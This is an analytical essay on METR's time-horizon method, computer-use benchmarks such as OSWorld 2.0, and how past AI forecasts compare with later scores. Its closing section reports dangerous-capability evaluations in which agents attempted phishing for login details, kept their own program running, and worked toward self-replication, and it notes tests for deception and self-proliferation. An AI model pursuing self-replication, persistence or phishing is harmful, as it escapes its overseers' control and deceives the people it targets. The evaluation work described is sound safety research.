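*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 software and research tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and one of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and each model tried each task about eight times.

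For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

The slope β is easiest to understand through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success shrink by a factor of e<sup>β</sup>. With β = 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, that factor is 1.82. With β = 0.3 it is 1.35, so length matters much less. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the two slopes give:

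| Time for a person | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 29% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With β = 0.6, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons.

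A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance of completing a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

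Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Among 2024 models, the doubling time was 143 days.

### Computer use compared with other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena and tests of science, contest mathematics and programming. METR ran almost no new experiments and mostly combined published scores with measured or estimated times for humans to complete the tasks.

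For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, so it could estimate both h and β. For others, including OSWorld, it had only a total score for each agent, which wasn't enough to determine both. METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed total. It also lengthened OSWorld's human times to allow for the students' failures, so a task that took two minutes counted as about 2.8 minutes.

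| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured from distance between human interventions | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the software and reasoning group. It mentioned inaccurate mouse clicks as a possible reason, but noted that these might not explain the low horizon on WebArena, where agents could read pages as text.

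The method doesn't work for the video questions, because a question about a long video need not take more steps to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. METR excluded a benchmark if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

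METR acknowledged that its computer-use estimate was weak. It had little data on domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether they would catch up or stagnate. It also expected benchmarks to be easier than real work, partly because developers can train on anything a program can score. As a check, METR recalculated its software horizons from total scores alone, and the results were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. However, this method overstated the growth on a programming benchmark whose true slope was well above 0.6. METR put task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena at the top of its list of useful further experiments.

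*BRIDGE* (2026) criticises METR's approach for relying on strong assumptions about how tasks are structured, and proposes estimating human times from models' results instead. The criticism fits the OSWorld estimate, which depends on a slope taken from software tasks.

### A prediction for OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, so we can use it to test that borrowed slope. The calculation below is an illustration, and METR did not publish it.

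Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the old OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Its odds of success were 0.835 / 0.165, or about 5.1, whose natural logarithm is 1.62. With β = 0.6, the horizon is 1.62 / 0.6 = 2.7 doublings above two minutes, or about 13 minutes.

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 96 minutes, which is 5.6 doublings of two minutes. The log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling, from 1.62 to −1.73, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%. XLANG Lab found a rate of 20.6% in *OSWorld 2.0*.

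With β = 0.3, the same calculation would have predicted about 49%. A slope of about 0.53 gives 20.6%. A forecaster using METR's assumed slope would have been off by less than six points, and would not have expected an agent that scored 83.5% on short tasks to do nearly as well on long ones.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, an exponential curve, which is far less accurate here. The curve would fit an agent that had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 is 48 times as long as a two-minute task, so the predicted success rate is 0.835 to the power of 48, or about one task in 6,000. Opus 4.8 completed more than one in five, so its chance of failing isn't the same in every minute.

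The calculation assumes every task has the median length. Task lengths vary widely in both benchmarks, and accounting for this would probably raise the prediction slightly. OSWorld 2.0's graders are also stricter. The human times aren't fully comparable either, since the old ones come from students and the new ones from annotators' estimates.

Faulty tasks affect the prediction more. If a tenth of the old tasks were broken and Opus 4.8 failed all of them, it completed 92.8% of the rest. Its horizon would then be about 38 minutes, and its predicted score on OSWorld 2.0 would be 31%. If it passed all the broken tasks, the prediction would be 13.5%. The real result falls between these two predictions, so it doesn't establish that the slope is exactly 0.6, but it is evidence against a slope as low as 0.3.

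XLANG Lab's breakdown by task length provides another check. It doesn't cover Opus 4.8, but it includes two other models that scored around 80% on the old OSWorld. The "Formula" column below assumes a score of exactly 80% on two-minute tasks, β = 0.6 and a typical task length for each group (30, 65, 112, 150 and 240 minutes).

| Time for a person | Number of tasks | Formula | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
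|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 28% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 16% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 11% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is off by at most about two tasks in each group, which is surprisingly good for a curve whose slope comes from programming tasks. But each group has so few tasks that many other curves would also fit.

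XLANG Lab argues instead that its results do not match the time-horizon pattern, because tasks under 30 minutes, which it classes as easy for people, were often still hard for agents. That result alone is not evidence against the method, since a model with a ten-minute horizon should fail most tasks that take 15 to 30 minutes. Individual tasks give XLANG Lab better evidence. In the hotel booking, for example, the drifting advertisement was an obstacle that nobody could have predicted from a horizon measured in human minutes.

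### Growth in computer use after July 2025

METR expected horizons to keep growing exponentially, and thought that even domains measured in seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. OSWorld's score history can be converted in the same way as above, again with two-minute tasks and β = 0.6:

| Date | Best or near-best score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | 12 seconds |
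| January 2025 | 38.1% | 1.1 minutes |
| August 2025 | 60.8% | 3.3 minutes |
| May 2026 | 83.4% | 13 minutes |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | 26 minutes |

From January 2025 to May 2026, the implied horizon doubled about every four and a half months. That is within the range METR found for software and reasoning, so growth continued roughly as METR expected. The last row is less trustworthy. A rise of about seven points doubled the implied horizon in two months, because near the top of the scale a few extra successes or a few faulty tasks greatly change the odds.

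Scores on OSWorld 2.0 don't have that problem because they are still far from the maximum. With 96-minute tasks and the same slope, Opus 4.8's 20.6% implies a horizon of about 20 minutes, compared with 13 minutes from the old test. Muse Spark 1.3's 32.0% in September implies about 40 minutes. That is one doubling in roughly four months, although different organisations ran the two tests.

The growth rate depends on the assumed slope, β, as heavily as the horizon does. The number of doublings between two scores is the change in log-odds divided by β. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same scores would imply twice as many doublings, and the doubling time would fall from about four and a half months to just over two. Total scores over time can show that agents are improving quickly, but estimating how fast their horizon is growing also requires some evidence about the slope.

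METR's estimate that computer use lagged software by two years also held up fairly well. If software horizons doubled every 143 days until they reached o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have passed 13 minutes in early 2024. Computer use reached 13 minutes in May 2026, a little over two years later.

### Software horizons in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 40 times the 40 minutes implied by Muse Spark 1.3's score on OSWorld 2.0. Computer-use horizons have therefore grown quickly without clearly closing the gap that METR found in 2025.

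Of the 2025 trends, the recent trend came closer to the 27 hours. If o3's horizon had doubled every 143 days, as in that trend, the leading model would have reached about 31 hours by 20 November 2026. Doubling every 207 days gives about 13 hours. Kwa and colleagues had been less confident in the recent trend because it rested on only seven leading models.

They had also used the longer trend to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029. At the latest pace, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach that length in about nine and a half months, or around September 2027. This date depends far more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. If the 27-hour figure were off by a factor of two, the date would move by only 3.6 months.

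METR's new tests also included work that a program can't easily score, and models did less well on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't imply that a model is equally good at choosing what is worth working on.

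### Objections and METR's replies

METR's estimates for individual models became very uncertain as the models approached the limit of its tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

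Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, accepted much of this in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but argued that the rate of growth is much more certain than any single horizon. If METR chooses unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's changes much less. METR has since addressed the shortage of long tasks by adding more.

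This defence is strong for software, where time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, but weaker for computer use, where METR had only a few benchmarks and had not measured how fast horizons were growing.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later collection, so it relied on expert estimates. Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks had never been properly tested with people. If METR systematically misjudged the length of these tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

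*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis supports METR's claim about the trend, but it could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which might also change the doubling time.

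Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely differed in difficulty for models between those that took humans 2 minutes and those that took 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had tried fitting a more flexible curve to each model without improving its predictions, but Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions from a single flexible curve shared by all models. They didn't dispute the exponential growth, but they saw no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than those METR had tested.

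In the OSWorld 2.0 calculation, nearly four of the 5.6 doublings between 2 and 96 minutes fall in that flat range. So on software tasks, an agent that scored 83.5% at two minutes would probably score above 15% at 96 minutes. But computer-use agents had already dropped to about 20% on tasks under 45 minutes. The slope of 0.6 may have worked partly by luck, since it averages flat and steep ranges that may not exist in computer use.

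Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how models perform in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on a commentator's own conversion between different measures.

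METR had anticipated part of this gap. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An agent with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore replace only one or two hours of work by someone who knows the project. Familiarity probably makes a similar difference in office work, because an accountant who prepares the same report every month is much faster than a student opening the program for the first time.

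Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness", which includes changing conditions and limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar rate. If that also holds outside benchmarks, the tasks models can complete in real work would be shorter than the trend suggests, but their length would grow at a similar rate. Naam disputes this, and reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

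A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and Kwa wrote that some tasks would need at least 98% to be worth automating. He estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. The original OSWorld has only 369 tasks across all lengths, and a far larger share of them are faulty.

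## Recorded forecasts compared with later scores

The OSWorld 2.0 calculation used a formula from 2025, but nobody had written down its answer before the scores came in. Forecasts recorded in advance are a stricter test. OSWorld suits this test well because a survey, a published scenario and two forecasting sites all contained forecasts with a score and a date for 2025.

### The AI Digest survey

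AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they found the 421 respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

The respondents were far from typical of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

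The survey asked for the best score on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Four of them had nothing to do with security:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Short desktop tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python projects | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
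| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means an agent's code performs as well as the code it started with, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as an expert's reference solution. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. On a fifth benchmark, the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

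The error in the 60% OSWorld forecast depends on which result is used. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3%, which matches Claude Opus 4.5's score, and later changed it to Agent S3's 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The forecast also put the 60% mark nearly five months too late, because CoAct-1 had already passed it in early August.

An error of 12.6 points is small compared with what simple methods would have produced. The middle two rows below extend the only two best scores on record at the time, 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% in December:

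| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | 48 points too low |
| Straight line | 43% | 30 points too low |
| Logistic curve | 54% | 19 points too low |
| Survey median | 60% | 13 points too low |

The respondents therefore correctly expected progress to speed up. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges for OSWorld did contain it. This suggests they judged their own uncertainty well, but it is limited evidence because every range was tested against the same outcome. If agents had stalled at 35%, most of the ranges would probably not have contained the result.

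### The lucky FrontierMath result

The FrontierMath median, which looks like the best forecast of the four, combines two groups that were both wrong. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. People who answered early had forecast a score for the end of 2025 that o3 exceeded before the end of 2024.

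AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after. The combined median could easily have been 10 points further from the actual score with a different mix of the two groups.

### The reasons people gave

Respondents who expected high OSWorld scores tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Those who expected low scores thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, since agents can use code for much of the work, though few forecasters knew that at the time.

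The pessimists were right that poor grounding was still an obstacle in 2024, but they wrongly assumed it would last. Knowing what agents lack isn't enough to predict how quickly developers can fix it.

Respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. They argued that coding suited the new reasoning models, that companies trained hard for this benchmark in particular, and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped at about 81%. Faulty tasks don't seem to explain this, because estimates of the error rate range from 5% to 10%, and the many models Epoch AI had tested solved 87% of the problems between them.

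Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the average estimated maximum score across the seven problems. Epoch AI suspects that those forecasters hadn't considered the maximum.

### AI 2027 and its 65% forecast

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland and Dean also worked on the survey, so the two sets of forecasts are not independent.

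A footnote in the AI 2027 scenario predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in "mid 2025", up from Operator's 38%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), written in mid-July, reported a best score of 45.2%, about 20 points short, and suggested that the milestone might take six months instead of three. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, but mostly agreed that progress was behind schedule.

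By the end of August the best score was CoAct-1's 60.8%, which was 4.2 points below the forecast. The repaired version of OSWorld came out between the earlier 45.2% result and this one, so the change of version may explain part of the sudden rise.

In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario was late "by weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come within about three points of the target on 29 September, and Agent S3 had reached 70% on 3 October, exactly six months after publication. How late the forecast looks depends on which kind of agent counts:

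| First agent to reach 65% | Score | Date | Delay after August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3, with ten attempts per task | 70% | 3 October 2025 | About 1 month |
| OSAgent, trained on OSWorld's own machines | 76.3% | October 2025 | Less than 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in its developer's test | 66.3% | November 2025 | About 3 months |

One reader of the October post objected that AI 2027 had referred to the original OSWorld. The reader estimated that the best agent would score only 55.6% on that version and called the forecast "a huge miss", but withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast after learning that some models had scored lower on the repaired version. Nobody can settle the point with official results, because XLANG Lab stopped testing agents on the old version.

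The other objection was that the forecast looked only five months ahead, so a one-month delay is about 20% of the period and a three-month delay is more than half. This reader argued that even a sceptic of the scenario would probably not have made a much larger error. The point is strong, since a straight line through the first OSWorld score and Operator's score would have given about 58% for August, which is closer to 60.8% than AI 2027's forecast was.

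The 65% forecast was therefore moderately too fast. That error provides almost no evidence about the rest of the scenario, or about the July post's suggestion that everything might run at half speed, which would put self-improving AI in 2029. Applying the error from the first few months to the whole two-year scenario assumes that everything in it is delayed by the same proportion.

A much less accurate forecast came from a commenter in the July discussion, who thought OSWorld scores might saturate at around 70% because the graders could not handle changes to websites. XLANG Lab repaired the graders within weeks, and the best score reached 90.2% a year later.

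### The 80% forecast and the authors' own grades

AI 2027 also forecast 80% on OSWorld for its fictional model Agent-1. The date of this forecast is less clear, because the company in the story finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025, but the score appears in a footnote to the section on early 2026, when the model is released.

If the forecast was for the end of 2025, the best public score was 7.4 points below it, although companies may have had better unreleased models. If the forecast was for early 2026, it was almost exactly right. "Early 2026" would mean the end of April under the forecast's convention of counting from the end of a period, and Holo3 scored 80.4% that month.

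In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded all the forecasts for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, and the project did not want that topic to dominate.

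The grading article gives more attention to SWE-bench Verified than to OSWorld. AI 2027 had forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the article puts the best actual score at 74.5%, an error of 10.5 points. Anthropic had reported 80.2% for a system that made several attempts and chose among them. Using that score would reduce the error to 4.8 points, so the grade depends on whether repeated attempts count, as it does with Agent S3.

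### Prediction markets

Versions of the survey's OSWorld question appeared on two forecasting sites. On Manifold, people traded on which ten-point band the best score would fall into. One copy of the market closed on 12 February 2025 with odds of 24% for a score between 80% and 90%, 21% for the 70s and 18% for the 60s. The implied median was about 74%. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 72.3% on 18 June 2025.

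| Forecast | When people made it | Target date | Forecast | Best score by then | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Manifold | February 2025 | End of 2025 | About 74% | 72.6% | About 1 point too high |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | End of August 2025 | 65% | 60.8% | 4.2 points too high |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% | 0.3 points too low |

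The markets' forecasts look much better than the survey's, but the traders had newer information. OpenAI published Operator's score of 38.1% in late January, after the survey had closed, so traders in February knew that the best score had risen by almost 14 points.

The 0.3-point error on Metaculus also involved a lot of luck. Only 11 people had made forecasts, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. A later estimate from 12 people was 71.9%.

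By the end, traders were arguing mainly about the rules. Lifland wrote on Manifold that the question should be resolved on the original OSWorld, as far as anyone could estimate the score. Others debated whether Agent S3's ten attempts were allowed. The rules excluded systems that used the official grader to pick their best attempt, but Agent S3 did not do this. They also excluded systems that spent more on computing than a person would earn for the same task. At $30 an hour, a two-minute task leaves a budget of $1, and ten attempts of up to 100 steps each could well cost more. Probably because of these doubts, traders still gave the correct band only an 83% chance just before the market was resolved in January 2026.

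### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She scored them on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
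|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably possible | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
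| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Progress in mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecasts. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open conjectures and questions. She hesitated over the journal paper only because some readers doubted that agents could explain their results well enough. In games, one Claude model finished Pokémon Red in May, and another finished Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours.

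The party and the wedding are the closest to computer use, since both consist largely of email, bookings, orders and lists. Cotra wrote that every component of the party seemed to be in place, yet she could find no clear case of an agent organising one. She thought an agent might manage it with more preparation and expense than a child's party is worth. For the wedding, she argued that demand was high and that she would have heard about the first success. This evidence is indirect, and she wrote it less than four weeks before Meta launched Muse. But it fits the OSWorld 2.0 results, where agents could do most of the steps of a long job and still fail to finish it.

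Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes out of ten by the end of December, so a count of two to four by mid-August is roughly what one would expect and doesn't by itself show a faster pace. The stronger evidence is that the milestone for mathematicians' work, which she had given only a 20% chance, was reached so early.

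She also forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by early March she considered this clearly too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference equals less than three weeks of progress, so she was evidently too quick to reject her forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

### Todd's review of 18 months

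In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd looked at a wider range of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had expected the least progress. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

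His own record includes some large errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, at least a year ahead of his forecast, and it was 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the other forecasters on his panel.

The AI Digest respondents had given a median of 40% for a date a year earlier. The survey had attracted people who expected rapid progress, and progress was rapid, so their success on that question is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

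Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, but he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of score gains in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The straight-line forecast for OSWorld at the end of 2024 had the same flaw.

The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early. The researchers had no earlier scores to extrapolate from, because AI had not yet solved any such problem.

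### From scores to consequences

The AI Digest survey also asked about effects outside the laboratory, and there the same respondents did much worse:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

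Revenue was almost twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Only 57.7% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual revenue figure. Their forecasts of official risk levels were also mixed.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an already outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had tripled that figure, as the more optimistic ones might have, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

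A good forecast of scores can go with a bad forecast of consequences because the second needs an extra judgment. The chance of a consequence C is

P(C) = Σ P(s) × P(C | s),

where the sum runs over all possible scores s. The score that agents later achieve tests only P(s), the forecast of how well they will do. It doesn't test P(C | s), the chance that a given score leads to the consequence. Suppose two people both forecast 73% on OSWorld. One believes that agents at that level will take over a quarter of office work, and the other believes they will take over 1%. Both made an excellent forecast of the score, and at least one of them is badly wrong about offices.

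In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Epoch AI notes that some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores mean less.

The consequences of AI agents are also harder to extrapolate than their benchmark scores. A benchmark has a fixed scoring rule and a series of earlier results, and developers work directly on raising the score. Whether an office adopts an agent depends on its price, on who is liable for mistakes and on how long people take to check the work.

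Forecasting adoption and revenue directly can be accurate. AI 2027 predicted that computer-using agents would struggle to gain widespread use in 2025, which AI Futures Project reasonably judged correct. It also forecast $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, close to OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. But its forecast for the next year was much too low. It put the largest company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion, according to Todd.

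Forecasters badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. But Todd points out that most of them correctly predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, so they could not have fixed their forecasts by assuming that everything would happen faster than they expected.

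## Forecasting dangerous agentic capabilities

The AI Digest respondents forecast OSWorld scores fairly well but did worse on questions about hacking and other dangers. Researchers use the term "dangerous agentic capability" for an ability to act that could cause severe harm, such as an agent's ability to break into computer networks without human help or keep copies of itself running on other machines. Companies now use tests of these abilities to argue that their models are safe, so a wrong forecast about them can do more damage than one about spreadsheet tasks.

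### METR's tests of 2023

METR began testing agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. An agent with this ability could make money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, giving each agent one attempt at each of 12 tasks.

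| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles | 1 of 4 |
| Eight harder tasks, such as setting up a language model on a rented server | 0 of 4 |

The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts. Their failures resembled those of early computer-use agents. In one task, an agent had to obtain a student's login details with a phishing email. (The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) The agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's sign-up form. Another agent had to make sure its own program would always restart, but issued a command that could have shut the program down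 permanently.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent capable of replicating should pass most or all of them, so failing them is good evidence that an agent can't replicate, but passing all 12 would be much weaker evidence that it can. They concluded that the four agents they tested were far from having this ability, but said the tests could not rule it out for near-future agents, which might have better scaffolds, extra training or larger models.

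Later developments have supported that caution. None of the four agents could see images, so the researchers expected an agent to count the dogs in a picture by finding image-recognition software or paying a person. Within a few years, leading models could process images directly. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which appeared 20 months after METR proposed its tests, notes that METR had tested separate skills instead of asking an agent to copy itself from start to finish. Copying is only part of what METR had in mind, since an agent that can copy itself may still be unable to pay for its server.

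In 2024 a Google DeepMind group led by Mary Phuong tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. The group found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. It also published professional forecasters' estimates of when later models would do well on its tests. Readers can check those forecasts only against later results on the same tests, not against high scores on OSWorld or a separate hacking benchmark.

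### Hacking scores and official risk levels

The 2025 survey is easier to grade. One question concerned Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. Agents must complete each task without hints about the intermediate steps. The best score was 35% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%.

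Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggests two reasons for the error. Some respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores and just said that the benchmark looked hard. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting both how good the agents would be and what the companies would disclose. Separate estimates for each would have made the mistake easier to find.

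The OSWorld result suggests that respondents underestimated progress in hacking. The table shows how much the odds of success grew over the year.

| Benchmark | Forecast growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
| Cybench | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |

The odds grew by nearly the same factor on both benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, models' scores on OSWorld and Cybench are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because both reflect general ability. If respondents had expected as much growth on Cybench as on OSWorld, they would have forecast about 71%, roughly halving their error.

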